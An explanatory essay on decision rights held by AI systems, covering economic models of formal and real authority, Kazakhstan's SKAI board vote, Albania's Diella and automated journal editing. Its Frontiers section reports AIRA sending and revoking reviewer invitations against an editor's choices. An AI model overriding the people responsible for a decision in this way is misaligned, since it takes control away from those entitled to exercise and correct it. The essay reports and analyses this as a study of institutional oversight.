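# Formal Decision Rights for AI Systems in Human Institutions

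## What a decision right is and when it is real

A decision right is recognised authority within an institution to settle a particular kind of question, such as whether to pay a claim, whom to appoint or which article to print. People hold most of these rights, alone or in committees, but some institutions have begun to extend them to AI systems. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a system called SKAI a vote on its board, and other organisations let software approve requests, block them or choose what to publish.

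A foundation could have an AI system read each grant application and write "fund" or "do not fund" at the top. In one version of the office, a manager then decides, so the system only advises. In another, the word "fund" releases the money, so the system's answer settles the matter. The software and all its answers may be identical in both versions. The two offices differ only in the rule about what follows from the answer.

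Whether someone holds a decision right does not depend on how good their answers are. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, since a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. Conversely, a human official's bad decision can still stand. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and attaches it to particular actions. In a team of AI research agents, for instance, the agent titled "critic" may find a flaw in an experiment but have no authority to stop the experiment.

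### Four powers and the steps of a decision

*Editorial power* is the power to select, change, accept or reject what an institution publishes. *Approval power* is the power to let a proposed action go ahead. A *veto* is the power to stop an action that others want to take. An *override* occurs when someone with authority over the decider replaces the decider's decision.

Approval and veto are easy to confuse because an official who must sign off on every decision holds both. Automated offices often separate them. The foundation could let the system's "fund" decision release the money and send every other file to a manager, which gives the system approval power but no veto. Or it could let the system reject applications and have people decide the rest, which gives it a veto but no approval power. The difference would matter a good deal to a rejected applicant, since only the second arrangement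 lets the system reject an application on its own.

To place these powers it helps to cut a decision into steps. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, counted four:

1. initiation, the generation of proposals;
2. ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
3. implementation, the execution of what someone has ratified;
4. monitoring, the measurement of how well the deciders perform, with rewards to match.

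They group initiation with implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both, and ratification with monitoring as "decision control".

The advising system acts at initiation. Approval power and the veto both apply at ratification. Editorial power can involve both steps. Accepting or rejecting a manuscript is ratification, but rewriting a paragraph is initiation because it replaces the author's proposal with a new one, and an editor who rewrites and then prints without further sign-off does both. An override before the money moves is a second ratification that replaces the first. An override after the money moves usually comes from monitoring, when somebody checks past decisions and reverses one. Software that only implements decisions, such as by sending the payment once a manager has clicked "fund", holds no decision right, though it may look autonomous.

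Fama and Jensen argued that separating the steps helps organisations survive when the people who make important decisions do not bear a major share of the gains and losses. In their account, such organisations keep decision management apart from decision control, so that no individual has exclusive rights of both kinds over the same decision. An AI system bears none of the gains and losses, so by this reasoning a foundation that lets one system both draft and ratify an award has given up the usual protection.

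The reasoning does not rule out an AI system that ratifies what people propose. Outside directors of companies also ratify decisions in which they may have little money at stake. Fama and Jensen argued that these directors take care because most of them hold senior posts elsewhere, and their standing as experts would suffer if control broke down while they were on the board. An AI system has no career to protect, and its vendor's reputation is spread over many customers, so the foundation would need someone else to do the monitoring.

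### Formal and real authority

The four steps show who formally holds a decision right, but not whether the person who ratifies a decision controls the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a model to answer that question in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

The model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who face at least three projects and can also do nothing. The projects look alike at first. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b. Their interests partly overlap, so if the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that neither would choose without information.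 Each then puts effort into learning about the projects. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; the agent does so with probability e.

Suppose that the principal keeps the formal right to decide. With probability E she is informed, and she picks her own favourite whatever the agent recommends. With probability (1 − E)e only the agent is informed. She then accepts his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither knows anything, and nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

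u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The term (1 − E)e measures the agent's real authority. It is the share of decisions in which his proposal becomes the institution's decision, although he has no right to decide anything.

Suppose the agent is an AI system. The foundation's manager studies one file in ten, so E = 0.1, and the system forms a usable judgement on 95% of files, so e = 0.95. The system then has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of decisions. The manager controls 10%, and neither has a usable judgement on the remaining 4.5%. The foundation's charter may still reserve every grant decision to the manager, and it would be an accurate statement of formal authority.

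In this position, the manager's formal right is worth little to the foundation. Aghion and Tirole point out that who holds the right matters only when both sides are informed, since otherwise the uninformed side defers anyway. Here both are informed on 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of files. If α = 0.8, the system's preferred outcome is worth on average four-fifths as much as the manager's own choice. With efforts held fixed, moving the formal right from the manager to the system would then reduce the expected benefit per file by 0.095 × 0.2 = 0.019 of B, or about 2%. The loss is small because most of the control had already passed to the system when the manager stopped reading.

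A sensible manager also reads less as the system improves. In the model, the manager's gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, studying a file is worth 60% of B if the system can judge half of the files, but only 24% if it can judge 95% of them. The system's real authority therefore rises both because e goes up and because E comes down. This holds when the two investigate at the same time. When the manager opens a file only after the system has made a proposal, as in Aghion and Tirole's sequential version, the amount of checking depends on α, the degree to which the manager can trust the proposals, rather than on e.

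Overload and urgency both weaken a superior's review. A superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and one with a short deadline checks it only briefly or, if α is high enough, not at all. A system that returns hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon can create both conditions at once.

The model fits AI systems imperfectly. Much of the paper concerns incentives. In the model, an agent whom nobody can overrule tries harder to become informed, and this extra initiative is one of the main benefits of giving up formal authority. There is no obvious reason why an AI system should read a file more closely because its answer will stand, so that benefit mostly disappears and the remaining benefit is mainly that the manager saves time. Giving an AI system authority can, however, affect the incentives of human staff. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports a model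 in which a firm may withhold authority from an AI system that performs better than its staff, because granting it authority would weaken the staff's incentive to invest in their own judgement.

An AI system collects no perks, so the agent's private interest also needs a substitute, and one candidate is whatever the vendor trained into the system. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI and argues that a system that sets the options can acquire real authority even though managers keep the sign-off. Park ran 20 two-option business scenarios on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which tunes a model towards values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After the training, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context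 gave legitimate grounds for a change. Customers can adjust their prompts and workflows but cannot loosen the vendor's limits, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation". If that is right, some of the 0.855 in the worked example belongs to the vendor.

Even an uninformed superior can sometimes constrain an agent. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the projects would bring the principal a loss and the agent can supply evidence that she can check without effort. She can then refuse to sign until the agent has ruled out the loss-making project. The foundation's manager could likewise refuse any award that lacks proof of the applicant's registration, without judging its merits. The system would still have real authority, but only over awards to applicants with that proof.

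Real authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who knows a proposal will be rejected does not make it. The count may also be low because the manager studied the files and agreed, or let small matters go to keep a reputation for intervening only on important ones. A low rate of people overriding an AI system therefore does not by itself show that the system has real authority.

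An institution that copies its organisation chart into software can take real authority away from people who hold it only informally. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a consumer-goods company that sets up an AI agent to pre-approve discount requests based on documented roles. The agent might correctly block a new regional director under company policy, yet be unable to recognise that the company relies in practice on someone else, who has no formal authority in the system. Among people, such informal arrangements persist because colleagues know whom to ask, but an agent that applies only the documented roles can end them.

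### Powers and immunities

So far "right" has covered several different things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, complained that lawyers also used the word indiscriminately, for what might be a privilege, a power or an immunity. Two of the relations in his scheme matter here. A *power* is the ability to change one's own or another's legal position, and anyone whose position can be changed in this way is under a *liability*. A person has an *immunity* when others lack the power to change that person's legal position, and those others are under a *disability*.

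A power and an immunity can exist separately, as a sale of land shows. Someone who offers to sell a field gives the buyer the power to create a contract by accepting. The seller can withdraw an ordinary offer before the buyer accepts it, but can't withdraw a binding option that the buyer has paid for. The buyer has a power in both cases but an immunity only with the option.

A decision right is mainly a power. Exercising it gives an applicant a new claim to money. An AI system is not a legal person, so a lawyer would place the power with the foundation and treat the system's output as the event that triggers it. Now suppose the manager may cancel any award as soon as the system makes it, without giving reasons or facing any consequences. The system's answer still changes the applicant's position, but the change lasts only as long as the manager accepts it, so the applicant depends on the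 manager just as they did when the system only gave advice.

A decision right that a manager can cancel closely resembles advice, but the two differ when the manager does nothing. In that case, a file goes unfunded if the AI can only advise, but is funded if the AI holds the cancellable right. The difference is negligible for a manager who reviews every award in time. For a manager who reviews only one file in ten, it may determine whether the other nine are funded. A cancellable right is therefore close to advice only when someone reviews the awards in time to cancel them.

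It also depends on cancellation having a low cost. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for arrangements in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost c. She then intervenes only when the correction is worth more than c. If recovering a grant costs the foundation 10,000 dollars in legal fees and lost goodwill, it will correct an error of 50,000 dollars but let one of 2,000 stand. The system therefore has something like immunity for its smaller mistakes, though no document grants it. Presidents have similar protection, because others can take back their authority only through the difficult procedure of impeachment.

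Some economists doubt that a subordinate can hold a protected right. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that nobody below the top of an organisation has formal authority, because the boss remains free to reverse whatever subordinates decide. Delegation to subordinates is only informal, and it lasts because both sides find it worthwhile to honour the understanding. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow that a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law may give an agent the right to make specific decisions.

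A manager can revoke a decision right conferred by memo, but not one conferred by statute. Baker and colleagues seem to be correct about the first kind. In their account, a human subordinate whose decisions keep being reversed may stop trying or leave, and this prospect restrains the boss. An AI system, as institutions now use them, poses neither risk, so its informal authority must rest on something else, such as the effort of checking its decisions or the lack of anyone to do it.

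### A test for a real right

A *nominal* right exists on paper and does not determine outcomes. Four questions help to tell it from a real one:

1. Does the decision take effect without a person adopting it?
2. Can it change the outcome?
3. Who can set it aside, and at what cost?
4. Who can withdraw the right?

A person always adopts the rule under which an AI system acts, and that explains where the system's decision right came from. The right can still be real, because nobody adopts the individual decisions made under the rule. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules rather than every action. It proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents, which is the set of actions that meet the conditions in force on meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional permission. Once the envelope is ratified, the system may act inside it, must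 ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Where the system can only estimate whether the conditions hold, the required probability can rise with the seriousness of the action.

A human signature on every decision does not prove that the system lacks real authority. Zheng and colleagues consider human approval substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. Otherwise, the approval step risks becoming ceremonial. If a manager signs nine files in ten without reading them, the system has real but not formal authority over those files.

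It is easiest to tell whether a decision can change the outcome when the decision is a vote. A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the result, given how everyone else voted, so a ninth vote on a board that has split six to two is not pivotal. Vetoes are harder to assess because a veto may have effects even if it is never used. If staff know that the system will block a certain kind of grant, they may never propose one. A veto's effect therefore has to be judged against what people would have done if the system had no say.

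Setting a decision aside can expose a person to extra blame, besides taking money and time. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a human decider who suffers an additional loss from a mistake that went against the machine's recommendation. Suppose a manager receives 1 unit of blame for an ordinary mistake and 2 for a mistake made against the system's advice. A manager who cared only about avoiding mistakes would depart from the advice when more than 50% sure it was wrong, but this manager will do so only when more than two-thirds sure. The system has no formal right, yet its recommendations are harder to reject than a colleague's opinion would be.

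Withdrawing the right differs from reversing one decision, and often a different body can do it. For example, a manager may cancel an award while only the board can remove the system. The right may also expand or shrink without being withdrawn. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continually adjusting an AI system's delegated authority as evidence comes in, so the system never holds a fixed right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of human influence, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. These conditions are practical as well as legal. If a foundation has dismissed its readers, its board can still vote to switch the system off, but the foundation will then have nobody who knows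 how to judge applications.

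## Board seats and cabinet posts held by AI systems

A director shares the right to decide with the rest of the board. One director's vote seldom settles a matter alone, but no fellow director can cancel it. An AI system with such a vote would therefore be better protected from being overruled than grant-reading software whose awards a manager can reverse at will. In 2025, the government of Kazakhstan set out to give an AI system called SKAI a vote on the board of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna.

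### SKAI's appointment

Samruk-Kazyna holds the state's stakes in oil and gas, mining, railways, energy and telecommunications companies. It has 96 billion dollars in assets, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. On paper, a board seat gives its holder influence, since the board decides on the terms of borrowing worth 1% or more of the fund's equity and on the purchase or sale of stakes of 10% or more in other companies, according to the Kazakh law firm Unicase (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*.

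Kanat Sharlapayev, an economic aide to the president, left the board of Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna fund on 25 September 2025. The government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) the next day. The fund announced the appointment on 2 October in *First in the Region* (2025), which introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. It analyses regulations, the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008. At a meeting with the other directors, who are all men, it appeared on a screen as a smiling young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

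The fund's notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange called SKAI an independent director, Unicase reports, meaning one without ties to the company that might bias their judgement. The fund later dropped that title. The chapter *Board of Directors* in its sustainability report for 2025 lists eight directors, four of them independent, and all four are people. It lists SKAI simply as a member. A document drafted in 2026 for a Hong Kong listing by the national railway company, which the fund owns, describes SKAI in the section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis". The trial may have been planned from the start, since bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* reported before SKAI's first meeting that it would take part "under a testing regime", though the fund's announcement did not mention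 a test.

SKAI seems unlikely to have been independent in the usual sense. A board supervises management, but SKAI works from the fund's own records on a portfolio company's hardware. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn how they had framed them. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) argues that AI can make a board less dependent on management, because directors can use it to check public disclosures and market data. This seems right for a tool that the directors control. But if the fund's management configures SKAI, the board gains another member that relies on management for information and can't call an outside expert when something looks odd.

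It is also somewhat unclear exactly what the government elected. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a "platform" that the board has used since September 2025, and a related "SKAI Assistant" as a combination of more than 35 software agents for personnel, procurement, finance and other tasks. The Russian-language annual report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, uses the name for a whole corporate "ecosystem" that includes a data warehouse. A human director remains the same person throughout a term of up to three years, but SKAI's operators could in effect replace the director without an election by installing a new model or rewriting its instructions under the same name.

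### Attendance, ballots and votes

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025. The official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), describes one contribution from it. After the prime minister stressed support for domestic producers, SKAI reported that purchases from them had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% from 411 billion a year earlier, and that the fund would significantly exceed its plan for the year. A competent staff member could have given the same briefing. The account mentions no vote by SKAI or anyone else.

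*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The quote shows that somebody recorded votes in SKAI's name, but not which way they went.

According to the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" without giving details. The board held 21 meetings in 2025. Five were in person, and 16 were absentee meetings, in which directors return ballots instead of gathering to discuss the agenda.

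These figures imply that SKAI took part in at least one absentee vote. The board met in person only five times that year, so at least two of the seven meetings after SKAI's election must have been absentee, and SKAI missed only one meeting. It probably took part in more than one absentee vote. The table lists three meetings for Yerbolat Dossayev, who joined the board on 20 December, so three of the seven fell in the last twelve days of the year. A board of ministers, officials and foreign executives is unlikely to have met in person three times over the holidays.

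There appears to be no public record of how SKAI voted on any particular proposal. Even one recorded dissent would show that the system's output could differ from the view of the prime minister, who chairs the board. A long run of agreement would be harder to interpret, since boards agree on most things.

SKAI was still on the board in 2026. In May, the stock exchange KASE counted eight directors in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), which is correct only if SKAI is included. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), a short press release about a later meeting on the January to July results, does not mention SKAI, but this is weak evidence that SKAI had left the board.

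The government can end any director's term early, and it may soon have reason to. On 1 December 2026 Zhenis Kassymbek became the fund's chief executive. The same day President Tokayev criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors", in Kemelova's paraphrase, and the government now has a month to prepare reforms. The president also called for more Kazakh-made AI, so the reforms' effect on SKAI is hard to predict.

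### The natural-person rule

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's Law on Joint Stock Companies provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person", in Unicase's translation. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other entity that the law treats as a person. SKAI is neither a human being nor a legal entity.

The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders raised the matter with the fund. In its written reply, the fund relied on a separate statute, the Law on the National Welfare Fund, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". The fund seems to be arguing that this special law leaves the choice of directors to the government and so overrides the general rule.

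Unicase finds this unpersuasive, for good reasons. The fund's own statute applies company law to the fund unless the statute provides otherwise, and it contains no criteria for who may be a director. A rule about who elects the directors doesn't determine who is eligible. If it did, the government could also put a company on the board, which Kazakhstan's domestic company law does not allow.

The defence is even harder to make because, according to the fund's sustainability report, the criteria for selecting and electing directors follow the Law on Joint-Stock Companies, which contains the natural-person rule. Even if a sole shareholder hardly needs protection from its own choice of director, lenders, bondholders and joint-venture partners also rely on the board's decisions, and they did not choose SKAI. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach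 of national law.

Even so, the board's decisions may never be annulled. Under Article 58, a director who missed a meeting or voted against a decision may challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. A shareholder may do the same if the decision harms their interests or the company's. Because the fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI, a challenge under these provisions would probably have to come from a dissenting director. Unicase still advises investors who deal with the fund's group to consider getting written promises of compensation in case a decision made with SKAI's participation turns out to be invalid.

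Unicase also asks how SKAI could cast an absentee ballot, whether another person would sign it, and whether the vote would count towards the quorum, the minimum participation needed for a valid decision. The quorum is the least worrying of these issues for 2025, because five people took part in all 21 meetings. On a board of seven or eight, that would have met a quorum of half the members without SKAI.

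The signature is more troublesome, because Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions. If an employee uploads the papers, runs the system once and copies its answer onto the ballot, the system's answer decides the vote. But language models can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can change the answer. An employee who is free to rephrase the question and run it again until the answer is convenient decides the vote instead. The signed ballot would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the fund would need to fix the prompt before the vote and keep a record of every run.

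Calling SKAI an "additional" member on a pilot basis may be a way to manage these problems. If the human directors form a complete board by themselves, a court could disregard SKAI and leave most decisions standing, though this would mean that SKAI's vote is legally dispensable.

Other jurisdictions have similar rules, though some also allow companies to serve as directors. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware company could not copy the SKAI appointment. Bana and Julka note that the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires each company to have at least one director who is an individual. Another company can therefore hold a seat alongside that person, but software cannot, because it has no legal personality. Unicase mentions that the Astana International Financial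 Centre, a zone within Kazakhstan that has its own company law, also accepts legal entities as directors.

Where companies can be directors, an AI system could acquire a board vote indirectly. A company would hold the seat, and its human managers would promise to vote as the system recommends. The company would have formal authority, but the system might have real authority for as long as the managers kept their promise. Bana and Julka believe that most legal frameworks do not permit core management authority to be transferred to AI, so a court might well look past the formal arrangement to who actually makes the decisions. They explain the insistence on human directors as a way to keep people accountable for what companies do.

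### When one vote matters

Even a lawful vote changes the outcome only if it is pivotal. The fund's board decides by simple majority, so a proposal needs five votes if all eight members vote. If the chairman has no casting vote to break ties, SKAI's vote is pivotal when exactly four of the seven human members vote yes.

If each person independently votes yes with probability p, the chance of this is

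P = 35 × p⁴ × (1 − p)³,

because there are 35 ways to choose the four who vote yes. For people who vote at random, p is one half and P is 35/128, or about 27%. For people who approve 95% of proposals, P is about 0.4%. The board had only seven members from SKAI's election until 19 December 2025, and a casting vote would also alter the result, so it is worth comparing the three arrangements.

| Board, with SKAI as one member | Others vote at random | Others each vote yes 95% of the time |
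|---|---|---|
| Seven members, four votes needed | 31% | 0.2% |
| Eight members, five votes needed | 27% | 0.4% |
| Eight members, chairman breaks ties | 23% | 0.2% |

How often SKAI's vote would decide the outcome depends far more on how the other directors vote than on the rules. The board considered 79 matters in 2025. At that rate, on an eight-member board without a casting vote, SKAI's vote would be decisive about 22 times a year if the others voted at random, but only about once in three and a half years if each approved 95% of proposals.

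Neither assumption is realistic, since directors hear the same arguments and tend to agree or disagree together. It might be more accurate to assume that the board passes nearly everything unanimously and is occasionally divided. If each human director votes at random on one matter in twenty and the rest pass without opposition, SKAI's vote is pivotal on 1.4% of matters, or about one a year. Even this may be an overestimate, because committees study many questions before they reach the full board and can settle disputes themselves. The audit committee alone reviewed 51 matters in 2025. At the end of that year, SKAI sat on neither the audit committee nor the committee for nominations and remuneration.

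The calculation compares a yes from SKAI with a no. Comparing the board with SKAI to the same seven people without it shows that the eighth seat can block a proposal that a bare majority of the people want, but can't pass one that they would have rejected. Seven people need four votes to pass a proposal, and adding SKAI raises the requirement to five. If the people split four to three in favour, the proposal would have passed without SKAI, but now it passes only if SKAI's vote is yes, because a no produces a four-four tie. If the people split four to three against, the proposal fails whatever SKAI's vote is.

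On the earlier board of six people and SKAI, SKAI's yes would instead have carried a proposal on which the people split three–three. If a court struck out SKAI's vote, a four–three decision from the autumn of 2025 in which SKAI voted with the majority would lose that majority. A five–three decision of the eight-member board would survive, because the people alone would have approved it by at least four to three.

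An AI system can influence a board through its analysis as well as its vote. The official account of SKAI's first meeting says the system can produce recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. If five of seven human directors favoured a proposal and SKAI voted against it, the proposal would pass by five votes to three. But if SKAI's analysis persuaded one of the five to oppose it before the vote, the result would be a four–four tie and the proposal would fail, which SKAI's vote alone could not achieve. The fund aims to expand its AI assistants across its companies, with up to 70% of decisions taken "with AI support" within two years. This might transfer more real authority to software than a single board seat does.

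An AI system may decide a board's votes without having a vote itself. Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, a task that usually falls to the chair. If directors agree to follow the system whenever they are evenly divided, it decides the cases where a single vote matters. This right is informal because the directors can withdraw it at the next meeting, but it would still determine more outcomes than a formal vote on a board that nearly always agrees.

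### Informal votes, observers and advisers

VITAL, the Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, was a predecessor of sorts to SKAI. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, appointed VITAL to its board in May 2014. According to Fergana News, VITAL voted on investments alongside the other members. Bana and Julka also report the vote, and add that VITAL assessed biotechnology investments on more than 50 risk parameters and helped steer the firm away from financial collapse. They take both the vote and the rescue from a 2017 Nikkei Asia article, so their account does not independently confirm either.

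According to some reports, the board also agreed not to invest in anything without VITAL's support. If so, VITAL held a veto and could stop an investment even when all five human partners favoured it, while an ordinary extra vote could stop one only when the partners were closely divided. But the partners could make such an agreement among themselves without making VITAL a director in law, and whether it had a vote or a veto, its authority lasted only as long as they chose to honour it.

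Most AI systems appointed later have had no vote. In 2024 International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system developed by the technology company G42. Aiden Insight follows the board's discussion in real time, identifies themes and offers analysis and recommendations, but cannot vote. A version released in 2025 runs on the group's own infrastructure and lets users look up the group's financial indicators. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales also appointed a virtual adviser, called Alice Ing, in 2024. These systems help initiate decisions, but only the directors ratify them.

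Lloyds Banking Group gave its system an even more modest role. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and counter their biases. Bana and Julka describe it as a pilot. The agent has no board seat, but its role in agenda planning matters because a board rarely decides a question that isn't put to it.

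Some evidence suggests that an advisory role can be useful. Researchers working with the Austrian company Giesswein brought AI into executive meetings to see how it affected the discussion. According to Bana and Julka's summary of the study, the system led executives to consider alternatives they might have missed, and it was most valuable when it interrupted settled patterns of thought and slowed decisions down. Its usefulness depended heavily on people willing to question its output. The executives kept the decision, so the study did not test whether giving the system a vote would have improved or worsened the results. A vote might even spoil the effect, if executives began to treat the system as an ally or an opponent instead of examining its arguments.

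Pippa Begg is chief executive of Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards. She expects that AI could eventually interrupt meetings to disagree with directors, but told Birchall that giving it a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot both a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon". In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

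### Albania's virtual minister

A ministerial post would give an AI system more power than a board seat, because a minister can often make decisions without the support of a majority of colleagues. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member that would oversee public procurement, to remove corruption from government contracts. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. A few weeks later, Polovinko suggested to Fergana News that SKAI's appointment might be partly a reference to the Albanian minister.

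The presidential decree was more modest than the announcement. It made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, so the legal power went to a human who already held office, and Diella was a project under his authority. Rama could have Diella reprogrammed, whereas an ordinary minister can refuse to sign what the prime minister wants and must then resign or face public dismissal.

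Diella might still acquire real authority over contracts if procurement officials had to award each one to the bidder it ranked highest. But an AI system could also hold the title of minister and only give advice. To know which arrangement Albania has, one would need to see the procurement rules and how often officials depart from the ranking.

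## Editorial power in journals, encyclopedias and newsrooms

At most scientific journals, software does part of an editor's work without holding a title, the reverse of Diella's situation. It checks new manuscripts, finds reviewers and sometimes writes a review. Any of these tasks can affect what a journal publishes, even when a person makes the final decision.

### From submission to decision

Journals first screen new manuscripts and can reject them at this stage without consulting outside experts. Software already does much of this screening, according to a survey of editorial tools by the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In 2025 the publisher Springer Nature ran nearly half a million manuscripts through a tool that checks for ethics declarations, clinical-trial registration and similar items. Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, uses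 a suite called AIRA (Artificial Intelligence Research Assistant) to look for plagiarism, manipulated images and suspicious references. AIRA's checks help filter out about 35% of submissions before an editor sees them.

If a manuscript passes, the editor looks for reviewers, which 75% of editors in one survey called the hardest part of the job. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Clarivate offer tools that rank candidates by expertise, workload and conflicts of interest. These rankings are only proposals when the editor sends the invitations, but AIRA can also send them itself.

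The reviewers then read the manuscript and usually recommend a decision. Nature Portfolio forbids them to upload manuscripts to outside services and requires them to disclose any use of AI. Taylor & Francis lets them use AI only to improve their language. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML let authors and reviewers say whether they preferred a ban on language models or a policy that allowed them for comprehension and polishing but not for evaluation.

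None of these rules gives AI the final decision. Frontiers' chief executive editor, Frederick Fenter, said that "accept and reject decisions always rest with a human editor, without exception," in a statement reported by Singh Chawla (2026) in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns*. Mirror, which publishes AI-written research on the inner workings of language models, may be an exception elsewhere, as it calls itself a fully automated journal.

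The 35% figure makes Fenter's "without exception" harder to interpret. A manuscript that never reaches an editor is, for its authors, effectively rejected. Fenter also says that a research integrity team oversees the automated checks, so staff may be deciding which manuscripts to stop. AIRA would have a veto in practice only if staff let its flags stand without examining each manuscript.

The Alignment journal is considering a milder automatic veto, which authors could lift themselves. At first, its screening software would only inform the editor. If the software proved accurate, it would return flagged manuscripts to their authors before any editor saw them. Authors could then resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

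### The Frontiers dispute

Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, resigned as an associate editor of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* in June 2026 over AIRA's invitations to reviewers. In early May the journal had asked him to handle a manuscript on the dynamics of neuronal networks, and he invited about half a dozen reviewers. Before any of them had accepted, AIRA began inviting others. Two of AIRA's invitees agreed to review the paper, though according to Okun neither had relevant expertise.

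Okun complained, and Frontiers told him to ignore AIRA's invitations and keep looking. When one of his own experts then accepted, AIRA revoked all his other invitations. Officials at the journal told him they could not turn the tools off, and he announced his resignation on 10 June. He told Singh Chawla that these were "not bugs but intentional features", meant to remove human editors as far as possible.

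Another editor at the journal, Shuzo Sakata of the University of Strathclyde, described a similar experience. He had already decided to reject a manuscript when the system invited another reviewer without his permission. Sakata no longer accepts the journal's requests to handle papers. Several other editors had not had these problems, although some had edited few papers there.

Fenter replied that editors keep full discretion. He said they can review every recommendation before an invitation goes out, choose whom to invite and in what order, and add or remove reviewers at any point. They can also pause the invitations, though he conceded that this was not clear in Okun's case. Frontiers opened an internal review of how the communication broke down. Fenter defended the automation, saying that the average time to secure reviewers had fallen by 30% in a year and that the company's data suggested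 80% of handling editors found the automation helpful.

Both accounts could be true. If AIRA sends invitations unless an editor stops it, editors have formal authority over the choice of reviewers but can exercise it only if they know about the pause and use it in time. Okun, who was nominally in charge, did act, but the software replaced his decision. This reverses the usual override, in which a person replaces a machine's decision. Since Frontiers built and configured AIRA, one could also say that the publisher overrode its editor through software.

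AIRA did not accept or reject Okun's manuscript, so the incident does not contradict Fenter's promise. But an editor who isn't a specialist in a paper's subject relies heavily on the reviewers' reports, so whoever picks the reviewers influences what the editor learns. In Sakata's case, the extra invitation did not by itself reverse the rejection, but it was a request for more advice on a question he considered settled.

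Okun objects to putting an editor's name on work that software did. But he favours using language models to find experts if the editor is consulted, and would even accept a fully automated journal if it were openly labelled as one.

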